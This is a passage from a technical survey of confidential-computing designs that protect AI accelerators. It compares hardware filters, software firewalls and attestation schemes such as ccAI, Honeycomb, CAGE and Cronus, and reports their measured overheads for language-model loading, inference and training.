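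1. The driver's enclave claims the GPU with a new processor instruction. The processor confirms that the GPU is a real device and that no other enclave owns it.
2. The root complex freezes the route. From then on, it discards any packet that would change a BAR or a routing register on the GPU or on any device along the path.
3. With a second new instruction, the enclave registers the addresses that lead to the GPU.
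4. Whenever the processor looks up one of these addresses in the page tables, it checks the result against the registered list. It refuses access to any program except the driver's enclave.
5. The driver checks the GPU's BIOS and resets the GPU to remove any hostile code.

If the host kills the enclave, no software can reach the GPU until the server restarts from cold, which erases the GPU's memory.

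DMA needs separate protection because the operating system can still redirect a transfer to different memory. The user's program therefore encrypts its data inside its enclave. The GPU copies the ciphertext into its own memory, and the driver starts a small program on the GPU to decrypt it there.

The checks in the processor involve only addresses and standard PCIe registers, so they would also work for other accelerators. All the code specific to the GPU's commands is in the driver, which has to run inside an enclave. Jang and colleagues adapted Gdev, an open-source driver, which limited their tests to an old GeForce GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory.

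HIX was 26.8% slower on average across nine test programs, and 154% slower in the worst case, a path-finding program that copies 256 MB to the GPU. The average understates the slowdown from encryption, since four of the nine programs ran faster with HIX than without it, mainly because HIX started up more quickly. The other five took about 71% longer on average.

The ratio of computation to copying explains most of the variation in slowdown. Adding two large matrices took 4.9 seconds instead of 2.1, while multiplying matrices of the same size took 47.8 seconds instead of 44.9. Running a language model that is already in the GPU's memory is closer to the multiplication. The tests ran on a real GPU but used software to emulate the new processor features, which only a processor maker could build, so they don't measure how fast those features would be in silicon.

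### HETEE: moving whole accelerators behind a switch

HETEE leaves both the processor and the accelerator unmodified. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* that earlier GPU enclaves require new CPU or GPU chips, may leak information through CPU-GPU traffic, and are constrained by the resource limits of the CPU's TEE.

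HETEE, as Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues describe it in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, puts accelerators in a guarded box with small servers, called proxy nodes, that run the accelerators' drivers. A security controller receives an encrypted job through an untrusted server and passes it to a proxy node, which runs it on a GPU. The controller then encrypts the results and returns them. When a GPU has no confidential work, the controller can connect it directly to an ordinary server. To control how a proxy node starts, HETEE's designers remove its boot chip and wire the empty socket to the controller, which also reloads the node's operating system between jobs.

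The controller handles whole jobs, so it does not have to interpret GPU commands. But the proxy node's operating system becomes part of the TCB, and a flaw in it could expose the job. Developers also have to change existing applications to submit work through a special interface.

Dhar and colleagues, who designed a competing system, report that HETEE's overhead is more than 2× for GoogleNet, a small image-recognition network. This single result is weak evidence about the overhead for large models. HETEE is also limited to one rack and about 60 nodes.

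### A controller that leaves the driver in the customer's VM

The competing system, published in 2024, keeps the guarded box but needs no proxy nodes. The driver runs in the customer's confidential VM, and a security controller in each rack stands between the VM and the accelerators. The controller has a table of each job's key and assigned devices.

When the VM sends data, the controller checks and decrypts it, then puts the plaintext in a buffer that only the intended accelerator can reach. If two accelerators in the same box exchange data, the controller checks that both belong to the same job but does not encrypt the transfer. Data going to an accelerator in another box travels encrypted between the two controllers. The driver needs a small change so that its DMA transfers go through the controller's buffers.

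The controller checks where data comes from and where it is going, without interpreting commands. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that watching the bus can't reveal how a device is configured, so their controller cuts the power to each accelerator before assigning it to a new customer, to reset it to its factory settings. This does not repair firmware that an attacker has permanently rewritten, so the accelerator must also reject firmware its maker did not sign.

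The reported overhead averages 1.5% to 5% for file storage, a database and image recognition. The maximum for image recognition was 5.3%, with the ResNet-34 network. In that test, the accelerator computed for 11.76 milliseconds and the controller added 0.01 milliseconds. Most of the overhead probably came from encryption in the VM.

These figures come from separate parts, not from a complete working system. Dhar and colleagues designed the controller's data path as a chip and calculated its timing, but did not manufacture it. They combined this timing with recorded traffic from an AMD confidential VM, a simulated storage drive and a real Huawei accelerator. The Huawei accelerator can't yet connect directly to AMD's confidential VMs.

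Their claim that one controller chip could serve 2,236 accelerators is also a calculation. It divides the chip's data rate by RetinaNet's input rate of only 5.4 MB per second. With ResNet-34 processing 16 images at a time, the same calculation gives 53 accelerators. The number of PCIe connections may limit the total further.

### Counting the traffic

The cost of an external filter depends on how many register accesses and DMA transfers pass through it. Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing*, an earlier preprint on the same controller, counted both. They used an FPGA to run singular value decomposition, a matrix calculation, on matrices of increasing size:

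| | 10 × 10 matrix | 20,000 × 20,000 matrix | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transferred | 1.6 KB | 6.4 GB | 4,000,000× |
| MMIO operations | 52 | 9,958 | 192× |
| DMA operations | 4 | 766 | 192× |
| Average data per DMA operation | 400 bytes | 8.4 MB | 21,000× |

The number of operations grew far more slowly than the amount of data because each DMA operation carried more, although Dhar and colleagues describe the two as linearly proportional. Both the smallest and the largest test had 13 register accesses per DMA operation. Large transfers therefore create little extra work for the part of a filter that checks registers, though the filter still has to encrypt every byte.

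From traffic recorded during unprotected runs, the researchers estimate that protecting the register accesses would add 0.04% to the latency on average, and protecting the DMA transfers 0.002%. They calculated the delay that encryption would add but did not time a run with it, so the estimates can miss delays that appear only with a real filter, such as extra copying or messages between the filter and the VM.

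The percentages also depend on how long the computation takes. In the same preprint, encrypting 4 KB took 1.47 microseconds on one processor core. At that speed, encrypting 6.4 GB would take 2.3 seconds, which is 0.002% of the running time only if the job lasts about 32 hours. If a model of that size were loaded to answer one short question, 2.3 seconds could be a large share of the total time.

The preprint also includes AI workloads. DNNWeaver, the neural network accelerator from the ShEF tests, made 4,344 register accesses and 362 DMA transfers, with no register accesses during computation. Training ResNet-50 on a GPU took about 294,000 register accesses, all during set-up, loading and shutdown. Across nine GPU training tests, the estimated overhead of protecting register accesses ranged from 1.2% to 2.5%. These results are more relevant to AI than the matrix results, but the overheads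 are estimates in both cases.

### ccAI: checking individual packets

ccAI provides stronger evidence on speed because its designers put a working filter in front of real accelerators. The filter is an FPGA board that plugs into the server's PCIe slot, with the accelerator connected behind it. A small kernel module called the Adaptor runs in the confidential VM alongside the accelerator's normal driver. Applications and drivers need no changes.

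The board reads each packet's header and looks up the packet type, sender, destination and address in two tables. The first table blocks unauthorised packets. The second selects one of three actions for the rest:

| Contents of the packet | Action |
|---|---|
| Weights, prompts and results | Encrypt or decrypt, and check for changes |
| Commands and program code that is not secret | Leave in plaintext, check for changes and check important register values |
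| Interrupts and harmless status information | Pass on unchanged |

The rules name the confidential VM as the permitted sender, but packets from the CPU don't usually show whether that VM sent them, so the filter relies heavily on the cryptographic tags to keep the host out. Packets in the last row aren't protected by tags, so whoever writes the rules has to make sure that none of them can expose or change anything important.

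A transfer to the accelerator has five steps:

1. The driver starts a transfer as usual, and the accelerator requests the data by DMA.
2. The board collects the addresses and sizes of the requests and writes them in batches to a buffer that the Adaptor can read.
3. The Adaptor encrypts the data, puts it in a staging buffer and notifies the board with a single register write.
4. The board fetches the data, checks it and decrypts it.
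5. The board sends the plaintext to the accelerator.

All PCIe devices use the same packet format, so the board's filtering doesn't depend on how a particular accelerator computes. The board does need a map of the accelerator's sensitive addresses, and it needs a definition of valid values for any register it checks, such as the one that holds the page tables' address. An outsider would struggle to write a complete set of rules for NVIDIA's GPUs because their registers are mostly undocumented. The Adaptor may also need an update for each new type of device.

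Wang and colleagues tested five accelerators: three NVIDIA GPUs, an Enflame GPU and a Tenstorrent NPU. With one request at a time, the overhead ranged from 0.34% to 2.40%. On an A100 running Llama-2-7B, total response time rose by 0.05% to 5.67%, rising most when the GPU handled 24 or more requests at once. The paper gives 5.67% as the maximum overhead, but the time to the first token rose by up to 6.13%. Models with 32 to 83 billion parameters, compressed to use fewer bits per weight, took 2.1% to 4.8% longer.

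Responses took roughly eight to ten times as long before the designers reduced the messages between the Adaptor and the board and sped up the encryption. They tested these improvements together, so it is unclear how much each one helped. The result shows that an estimate based only on the original traffic can miss much of the delay.

The four designs divide the work differently:

| | Location of the filter | Where device-specific knowledge is needed | Reported overhead | Basis |
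|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIX | Root complex and memory management unit of a modified CPU | Driver in an enclave | 26.8% on average, 154% at worst | Real GPU, emulated CPU changes |
| HETEE | PCIe switches in a rack | Driver on a proxy node | More than 2× for GoogleNet | Account by Dhar and colleagues |
| Security controller | Controller in a rack | Driver in the confidential VM | 1.5–5% on average | Chip design, recorded traffic, partly simulated devices |
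| ccAI | Board in front of the accelerator | Filter rules, Adaptor and driver | Up to 6.13% | FPGA board with real accelerators |

ccAI's board serves one accelerator and one VM at a time. It also does not fit GPUs that use NVIDIA's SXM connector, as many of those in large AI servers do. Wang and colleagues believe they could adapt the design to other connectors if the makers published the data formats. A PCIe filter also cannot see data that GPUs exchange directly over NVLink, so a model split across several GPUs would need separate protection.

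### The plaintext behind the filter

The main objection to an external filter is that an unmodified accelerator has to receive plaintext, so in ccAI and the security controller, weights and prompts are unencrypted between the filter and the accelerator. Someone who attached a PCIe analyser there could repeat the Hermes Attack and rebuild a model from the recorded traffic, even if the encryption between the host and the filter were strong.

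HIX is better protected against a passive probe, because the data crosses the link encrypted and the GPU decrypts it. But the commands are in plaintext and HIX checks access in the processor, so an attacker with special hardware on the link could send the GPU false requests that no filter would check. This is one of the physical attacks that Jang and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

The other three systems have the filter and the accelerators in a closed box to keep people from reaching the link. The security controller's box has pressure and vibration sensors, and the controller resets the hardware if they detect tampering. ccAI's chassis has sensors for conditions such as pressure and temperature. A security module on the board reads them periodically and adds the results to the attestation report.

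Once a job is running, a reset can erase the keys and data before an attacker has attached a probe. A warning in an attestation report helps only if the user requests a new report in time, or if the system stops automatically when a reading looks wrong.

Neither Dhar and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report trying to break into such an enclosure, and their performance tests don't show whether the sensors would detect a careful attacker. Their case for physical security therefore rests on the enclosure's design and on how similar sensors have performed in other products.

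Even perfect sensors would detect only changes made after the box was sealed. If the cloud provider installs the accelerators, it could add a probe before closing the lid, and every later reading would look normal. Users therefore have to trust whoever assembles and seals the box, and whoever reseals it after replacing a faulty card. The sensors must also keep working when the power is off, or an attacker could unplug the box and fit a probe before the next customer uses it.

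The filter needs no sealed box to protect against a hostile hypervisor or an administrator working remotely. Protecting against someone who can touch the hardware does require the box, which serves the same purpose as an H100's chip package but has to cover a much larger area of exposed wiring. Accelerators that encrypt the PCIe link themselves avoid leaving data exposed on that wiring, but this requires new hardware.

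## Software firewalls

A server's owner who cannot replace an accelerator or put a filter board in front of it can still build the firewall in software. Trusted code on the host then controls which registers the driver may write, which memory the accelerator may access and which programs the accelerator may run. Hardware still enforces many of these limits, for example through page tables or the memory filters in Arm and RISC-V processors.

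Designers choose software firewalls mainly for GPUs that they can't change and for phone chips, where the GPU shares its memory with the processor. In their survey, Wang and colleagues recommend host-side protection to cloud providers that use commercial accelerators, because providers can install and upgrade it with a patch. Software can also make up for missing hardware, such as the memory management unit that the Raspberry Pi's VideoCore IV GPU lacks. Without that unit, a program on the GPU can write anywhere in memory.

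### Honeycomb: checking a program before it runs

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lets customers who don't trust each other share an ordinary AMD GPU. Most firewalls check accesses as they happen, but Honeycomb does most of its checking when a GPU program loads. Its validator reads the program's machine code and tries to prove that no memory access can leave the permitted region. Checking machine code instead of source code means users don't have to trust the compiler, whose tools total about two million lines of code for this GPU.

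Each application has a private region of GPU addresses that its programs can write to freely. The programs' code and arguments are in a read-only region, so a program can't rewrite itself after passing the check. The validator also rejects programs that could jump to an unchecked instruction, and programs that read a register before setting it, since the register might contain someone else's data.

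### A program that passes and two that fail

Mai and colleagues give the example of a program that fills an array with a single value. It runs as 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one 4-byte number. If the array starts at address *base*, thread *t* of block *g* writes to:

address = base + 4 × (256g + t)

The validator works out this formula from the machine code and inserts the largest possible values, g = 127 and t = 255:

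base + 4 × (256 × 127 + 255) = base + 131,068

The last write therefore ends at *base* + 131,071. The application chooses *base* when it launches the program, so the validator relies on a precondition supplied by the developer, here that *base* is at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the private region. The region starts at address 0, so no write can land below it. Under that precondition, every write stays inside the region and the program passes validation.

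A monitor checks the precondition against the actual value at each launch. If the private region ended at address 1,000,000, the monitor would accept an array at 800,000 but reject one at 900,000 because it would run about 31,000 bytes past the end.

Suppose the developer changes the program to write to every second position. The furthest write then starts at base + 8 × 32,767, or base + 262,136, but the precondition guarantees only 131,076 bytes, so the validator rejects the program. The developer can fix this by stating a stricter precondition, which the monitor will enforce.

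A program that reads an array index from a second array, as in `a[b[i]] = 5`, fails for a different reason. The validator does not track most values in memory, so it must treat `b[i]` as if it could hold any value. The developer has to add a check that runs every time the program uses such an index.

As an exception to this rule, the validator can treat the block size as a constant because it is in the read-only region. Even the array-filling program would fail validation without this exception, because it reads the block size, 256, from memory and multiplies by it, and the validator cannot analyze multiplication by an unknown number.

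### Two monitors around the driver

Honeycomb has a monitor on each side of the driver because a proof about one program doesn't stop a hostile driver from launching a different program or mapping one customer's memory into another's address space.

The first monitor runs inside each customer's confidential VM, at a higher privilege level than the VM's operating system. It runs the validator, checks the preconditions and puts approved launches in the command queue. It also encrypts data on its way to the GPU, where a small trusted program decrypts it.

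The second monitor runs beneath the GPU driver in a separate VM and intercepts all the driver's register accesses. It records which application owns each page of GPU memory and refuses page-table changes that would give one application's private page to another.

This monitor also makes the driver follow a safe start-up sequence. Mai and colleagues found no public specification of that sequence for their GPU, the RX 6900 XT, so they recorded a normal start-up and studied the driver's source code. In the process they found five security bugs in AMD's driver, which, for example, switched on queues before setting all their parameters. Linux 5.19 included the fixes. Rules based on observation may miss a dangerous register that the driver doesn't normally use.

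Because every program on the GPU has passed the validator, applications can exchange plaintext inside the GPU's memory. In a two-stage image-processing test, a 4K frame took 679 microseconds this way and 18,579 microseconds through an encrypted buffer on the host.

### What Honeycomb costs

Across 23 applications, running times with Honeycomb ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than on an ordinary Linux system. Some programs ran faster because Honeycomb uses a simpler driver. The language model BERT took 2% longer to answer a request, and fine-tuning GPT-2 took no longer. Both models are tiny by current standards, with 110 and 124 million parameters.

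The average hides large differences between the individual costs:

| Cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transfers | Graph search that moves 400 bytes 108,000 times | 42% slower than without encryption |
| Checks inside GPU programs | Molecular simulation | 19% slower; no slowdown after moving one check out of an inner loop |
| Launch requests | Empty program | 25.06 microseconds instead of 13.15 |
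| Validation | All programs for fine-tuning GPT-2 | 162 milliseconds, once |

Mai and colleagues measured an incomplete system in which the driver's VM ran without AMD's memory protection, because they had trouble passing the GPU into a confidential VM.

### What the validator can't prove

Matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in language models, has regular access patterns that the validator handles well. It needed no added checks in BERT. The GPT-2 test needed 44 checks among 7,202 memory instructions because one step sorts data using indirect addresses. That sorting took less than 0.02% of the running time. Nine of the 19 scientific benchmarks also needed checks.

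The validator can also reject safe programs. One compiler turned the expression −1 − x into a single instruction that flips every bit of x. The validator did not recognise this as arithmetic, so the developers had to rewrite the code. The validator also rejects programs that calculate the destination of a jump while running. A more powerful analysis would accept more programs, but it would add to the code that users must trust, and the theorem prover Z3 alone has about 525,000 lines.

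Developers also have to write the preconditions. The GPT-2 test needed 1,529, although a script could generate many of them. Getting PyTorch to use the validated programs was harder, and the researchers eventually patched the layer beneath PyTorch instead.

The 2% figure for BERT may not apply to a modern chatbot. Many language-model servers store each conversation's intermediate results in scattered blocks and find them through a table, the same pattern as `a[b[i]]`. Honeycomb's tests did not include such a server, so the overhead of checking these lookups is unknown.

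### StrongBox: guarding a GPU that shares memory

On many phone chips, the operating system can read the GPU's data directly from main memory. TrustZone's memory filter has too few regions to protect a GPU task's scattered code and data. *StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit at eight regions.

StrongBox therefore adds a second stage of address translation, which can block access to individual pages. Most Arm processors of this kind already support this second stage but leave it off because phones rarely run a hypervisor. The ordinary driver still allocates memory and schedules tasks. Before a confidential task starts, trusted code in the secure world takes control of the GPU's registers, blocks the operating system from accessing the task's memory and only then decrypts the data. When the task ends, the user receives encrypted results.

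The GPU runs one task at a time, so a hostile task can't run beside the protected one. On an Arm development board, benchmarks ran 4.70% to 15.26% slower. Deng and colleagues trust all the software in TrustZone's secure world, including its operating system and applications.

### CAGE: swapping an empty task for the real one

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) no longer requires users to trust the secure world. It puts the monitor in a separate "root world" and gives each customer a protected area called a realm. CAGE, which first appeared in 2024, uses the monitor to extend this protection to accelerators. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA*, describe how it handles a GPU task:

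1. The untrusted driver prepares a "stub" task with the GPU program and buffers of the right size, but no confidential data.
2. The monitor closes the GPU's registers and the task's code to other software and devices.
3. It checks the program, the buffer descriptions and the order of tasks against authentication codes from the user.
4. It replaces the stub buffers with real ones in the user's realm and builds a new page table, after checking the driver's version for forbidden or duplicate mappings.
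5. It confirms that no other task is hiding on the GPU and writes the start command itself.
6. When the task finishes, it clears the GPU's caches and reopens the registers. The results stay in the realm.

The GPU also gets its own table of permitted memory, which the monitor changes for each realm. One customer's task therefore can't use the GPU to read another customer's realm.

The driver never handles the real data, so CAGE doesn't need to encrypt it for the driver as StrongBox does. Under CAGE, the benchmarks ran 0.58% to 5.31% slower, and three small image-recognition networks ran 1.24% to 7.64% slower. These figures could differ on real CCA chips because the test board had no CCA hardware. Wang, Lu and colleagues substituted older instructions with similar delays, and the board did not perform CCA's new check on each memory access.

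CAGE also works with FPGAs, which have their own memory that CCA's checks can't cover. The monitor blocks access to the FPGA's registers for the whole job and wipes the memory the job used before restoring access. The overhead in the FPGA tests was 9.61% to 16.30%.

An untrusted driver creates a risk if it can also supply the GPU's firmware. Wang and colleagues cite an attack on designs of this type, including StrongBox and CAGE, in which malicious firmware steals or alters the protected data. CAGE's threat model assumes that the accelerator's firmware is genuine and free of bugs. The monitor therefore needs a reliable way to verify the firmware before giving the GPU any data.

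### Cronus: a separate driver for each accelerator

*CRONUS* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) keeps the drivers inside the trusted area but separates them from one another. It divides TrustZone's secure world into partitions, each containing one device, its driver and a small operating system. A customer whose job uses the processor and a GPU has to trust the partitions for those two devices, but not the one for a neural accelerator in the same server.

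The division also limits the effects of faults. If a GPU driver crashes, Cronus restarts that partition in a few hundred milliseconds, while rebooting the whole machine would take minutes. Several customers can share an accelerator if it can separate their tasks. In tests, sharing raised throughput by up to 63.4%.

A hostile operating system could still attack by reordering or repeating the messages between partitions. Cronus sends these messages through shared memory that the operating system can't reach. The sending partition doesn't wait for an answer unless it needs one, which avoids many slow switches between partitions. Protected jobs took less than 7.1% more computation time.

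Before sending data, a user receives a signed report that covers the software in the partitions, the accelerator's public key and the server's hardware layout. Cronus fixes that layout at start-up and rejects any layout in which two devices have the same register addresses. Without this check, the host could direct the driver's commands to the wrong device.

### SAGE: using time to verify a GPU

An older GPU may have no secret key to sign a report with. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) verify the GPU with software instead, and conclude that their method is already practical on GPUs without special hardware.

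Software attestation usually relies on a timed checksum. The verifier sends the device a random number, and a program on the device combines it with its own code to compute the checksum. The random number prevents an attacker from preparing the answer in advance. An attacker who has altered the program can try to calculate the checksum from a clean copy, but this takes extra instructions. If the unaltered program needs 100 milliseconds and the forgery needs 110, the verifier can tell them apart with a limit of 105 milliseconds.

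This method works only if the verifier knows exactly how fast the device should be and the connection's delay is steady. An attacker with a faster GPU might make up the lost time. According to Wang and colleagues, software attestation also protects only the running system and can't establish a chain of trust from start-up. SAGE relies on an Intel SGX enclave on the host to protect its keys, so the processor remains in the TCB.

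### How much code users have to trust

The table uses Wang and colleagues' counts of the trusted code in each design. Because these counts are rounded, they differ slightly from the designers' own. For example, Deng and colleagues count 1,366 new lines in StrongBox.

| Design | New trusted code (lines) | Existing trusted code (lines) | Accelerator driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 31,500 | AMD's firmware, not counted | Untrusted |
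| StrongBox | 1,200 | 500,000 in Arm's monitor firmware | Untrusted |
| CAGE | 1,300 | 533,000 in the monitor and realm manager | Untrusted |
| Cronus | 6,400 | 535,000 in the monitor and secure hypervisor | Trusted |
| NVIDIA H100 with Intel TDX | 9,600, within the driver | 35,000 in Intel's TDX module; firmware not counted | Trusted; 1.4 million lines |

Honeycomb's 31,500 lines of code consist of 12,300 for the validator, 9,800 for the monitor in the customer's VM and 9,400 for the monitor beneath the driver. The survey leaves out the supporting code for the Rust programming language, which Mai and colleagues put at 50,864 lines, bringing the total to about 82,000. They describe this total as 18 times smaller than a Linux-based system, but that ratio counts only the Linux kernel and its GPU driver. With AMD's GPU libraries included, the Linux-based system has about 23 times as much trusted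 code as Honeycomb.

The H100 has a hardware firewall, but its users must still trust NVIDIA's kernel driver. That driver has 1.4 million lines of code, not counting CUDA, and only 9,600 of them are for confidential computing. Cronus's line count also excludes its drivers. Gdev, one of its drivers in the survey, adds about 300,000 lines.

Line counts don't measure how much damage a bug can do. A flaw in CAGE's 1,300 lines of monitor code could expose every customer on the machine, because the monitor has the highest privilege level, while a flaw in one VM's copy of NVIDIA's driver would mainly expose that VM's owner. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend moving code out of the monitor where possible, even if the total amount of code stays the same.

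### Choosing between software and hardware

Software's main advantage is that it can protect accelerators people already own. Like a firewall on an FPGA, it is also easier to repair than a circuit in silicon. Mai and colleagues argue that a validator could be updated to reject a new kind of attack long before new hardware reached data centres. StrongBox, CAGE and Honeycomb protect data even if the accelerator's driver is hostile, which NVIDIA does not.

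Only someone who controls the machine's privileged software can install such a firewall. Phone makers usually have that control, but a cloud customer must persuade the provider to install the monitor and must then verify it through attestation. All five designs in this section are research prototypes, so there is little evidence about how often their monitors would need repair in daily use.

Hardware protects better than software against an attacker with physical access to the machine. Jiang and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who tap the bus, and the survey lists Cronus among the designs that send plaintext over the link to the accelerator. Honeycomb encrypts that data but, like Graviton, relies on the GPU's memory being inside the chip package. But the card that Mai and colleagues tested has separate memory chips on the board, where a probe could reach the connections.

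A hardware firewall can also keep working after an attacker has taken over the host's most privileged software. Graphcore's ITX does this because its keys and access controls are outside the host. NVIDIA's design offers less protection in that situation, because an attacker who broke Intel's TDX module could take the session keys from the customer's VM.

For a provider with a guarded data centre of older GPUs, a software firewall could stop a rogue administrator working remotely, with a modest loss of speed.

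## Staging buffers, their cost, and direct memory access for verified devices

The CPU blocks the GPU's DMA to a confidential VM's memory, and the GPU's firewall blocks the VM's PCIe requests to GPU memory, so the VM and GPU must exchange encrypted data through a staging buffer.

Each exchange requires copying and encryption at both ends. *ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi et al., 2024) counts three copies for a typical transfer through a staging buffer, plus two rounds of encryption or decryption in software and two in hardware. According to *PipeLLM*, NVIDIA's CUDA library avoids one copy by reading plaintext from private memory and writing the ciphertext directly into the buffer. The GPU's copy engine decrypts in hardware, so the CPU does the slow part of the work.

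Confidential mode also prevents network cards from exchanging data directly with GPU memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), which rules out a faster route for network traffic. Asad and Grunseid point out that this limit affects services that process prompts on one server and generate the answers on another. These services must move each conversation's intermediate results through the staging buffers of both servers.

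### Which step limits a transfer

Suppose a VM sends 80 GB of weights to a B200 GPU. Without confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB/s over the PCIe link. One CPU core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM. The two steps take:

Encryption: 80 ÷ 13.9 = 5.8 seconds

Transfer: 80 ÷ 51.6 = 1.6 seconds

The whole job would take 5.8 seconds if the steps overlapped perfectly and 7.3 seconds if they ran one after another. At the measured rate of 10.2 GB/s it takes 7.8 seconds, so the steps probably overlap very little, although other delays could produce the same total. Encryption is clearly the bottleneck. If the steps run one after another, doubling the link's speed would cut the total from 7.3 seconds to 6.5, while doubling the encryption speed would cut it to 4.4.

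Adding CPU cores does not speed up transfers to a GPU, because each GPU has one secure session with the VM and the current software runs that session on a single core. With 16 threads sending data at once, the rate to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. Several GPUs can still load in parallel because each has its own session.

The rate varies between systems. *PipeLLM* reports 55.31 GB/s on an H100 without confidential mode and 5.83 GB/s with it, so loading the same 80 GB would take 13.7 seconds instead of 1.4. Elsewhere in their paper, Asad and Grunseid give a much lower figure of 3.5 GB/s for the B200 and do not explain the difference. At that rate, loading would take 23 seconds.

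The weights usually have to be read from disk first, which requires a second staging buffer. In *CVM-STORE*, Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) measured disk reads on an AMD server. An ordinary VM read at 13.41 GB/s and a confidential VM at 6.56 GB/s. With Linux's standard disk encryption, the confidential VM read at 4.10 GB/s, or 19.5 seconds for 80 GB. On such a machine, the disk could delay loading more than the GPU does.

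Sommer and colleagues recovered most of the lost speed by encrypting some data while transferring other data. They also used AEGIS, a family of ciphers whose fastest version ran about six times as fast as AES-GCM on the same processor. A GPU could benefit from a faster cipher only if its copy engine also supported that cipher.

### Loading, first token and steady generation

Slow transfers matter most when a model loads. After that, the weights stay in the GPU's memory and little data crosses the link, so any slowdown at this stage has other causes. The time to the first token depends mainly on how long the request waits in a queue and how long the GPU takes to process the prompt. Generation then repeats one short step for every token.

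*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares two models running with and without confidential mode on a rented Google Cloud machine with one H100. It reports that with confidential mode on, the first token took 21.8% longer for Mistral-7B and 27.8% longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

These two figures are a poor measure of the GPU itself. The average wait for a first token was between 280 and 504 seconds, because the test sent 5 or 10 requests a second to a server that completed no more than about 1.5 a second in a separate test. Requests spent most of that time in a queue, which grows whenever the server slows down. In the separate test, which kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the first token took 9.7% longer in confidential mode with Qwen3 and 1.7% to 6.0% longer with Mistral once the server was busy. With fewer requests,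 Mistral's first token sometimes arrived earlier in confidential mode.

The same test shows that a protected server reaches its capacity at a lower load. With Qwen3, the protected GPU peaked at 0.84 requests a second with 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected one peaked at 1.01 with 40. At 32 simultaneous requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. Wang, Waqas and Smith suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

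Asad and Grunseid found much smaller slowdowns on B200s, but only with the right software. The table compares the drop in throughput in the two studies, as a share of unprotected throughput.

| GPU and model | Requests at once | Delay to first token | Fall in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Mistral-7B | 100 | 1.7–6.0% across the busier tests | 14% |
| H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40 | 9.7% | 17% |
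| B200, Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 64 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 64 | 58% | 39% |
| B200, Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1–32 | Not given | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | Not given | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | Not given | About 3% |

On a single GPU, the slowdown came mostly from small messages. Starting a program on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45, because the command must go through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid built a simple test that imitates a language model and starts about 181 GPU programs for each token step. One step took 6,358 microseconds in confidential mode and 2,644 without it. When they recorded all the programs as a single CUDA graph, which the software can start with one command, a step took 2,589 microseconds in confidential mode and 2,500 without it.

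They estimate the delay per step as the number of commands times 12 microseconds. This matches their test of vLLM, a common language model server, where about 185 commands added 2.28 milliseconds per step. But it accounts for only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that protection added to the 181-program test, and the extra time per command was longer with eight GPUs, so 12 microseconds is better treated as a minimum.

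The 39% slowdown with Qwen3-8B has a different cause. The serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the staging buffer and the software waits for it, so the GPU sits idle. Its utilisation dropped from 74% to 57%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. As of June 2026, the standard serving programs did not include this change.

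Wang, Waqas and Smith did not trace where the time went on the H100. Their 14% to 17% figure could come from the same software problem, the older GPU or the cloud machine, and nobody can tell which without repeating the test with modified software.

Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs adds a delay that software cannot remove. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200s by roughly 10% to 18% and made small writes take about four times as long. GPUs exchange large amounts of data to process a prompt but only small amounts to generate each token. With eight GPUs and a 1,024-token prompt, throughput fell by 14.4% when the answers had 256 tokens and by about 3% when they had 2,048. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the speed.

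Training exchanges data constantly, so it slows down more. On eight B200s, it took 11% to 13% longer in most tests and 24% longer in one that used 8-bit numbers.

The H200, an H100 with more memory, falls between these two generations. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same transfer bottleneck on the H200 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As on the H100, the slowdown shrank as batches and prompts grew, because the GPU spent more of its time computing.

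### When the model does not fit in the GPU

These results all apply only when the whole model stays in the GPU's memory. If it does not fit, the software keeps part of it in the VM's memory and swaps pieces in as needed, and every piece must go through the staging buffer.

*PipeLLM* reports that confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88.2% when OPT-66B, which needs 132 GB, ran on an H100 with 80 GB. The link explains nearly all of this loss, since the software moved about 64 GB/s without protection and only 6 GB/s with it. Fine-tuning the smaller OPT-30B was 36.2% slower. Even a model that fits in GPU memory can cause swapping, because a busy server also has to store the intermediate results of every conversation.

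PipeLLM's remedy is to encrypt data before the application requests it. This is possible because language models use their memory in regular patterns. A program that loads a model layer by layer, for example, always needs the layers in the same order. PipeLLM works between the application and the GPU, so the application needs no changes:

1. It watches the transfers. Large ones, usually over 128 KB, contain weights or stored conversations. Small ones contain prompts and answers.
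2. It predicts which large block the application will send next.
3. It encrypts that block in advance and keeps the ciphertext in the VM's private memory.
4. It makes the original block read-only. If the application tries to change it, the processor raises a fault and PipeLLM discards the outdated ciphertext.
5. When the application sends the block, PipeLLM checks the address and length and moves the finished ciphertext to the staging buffer.

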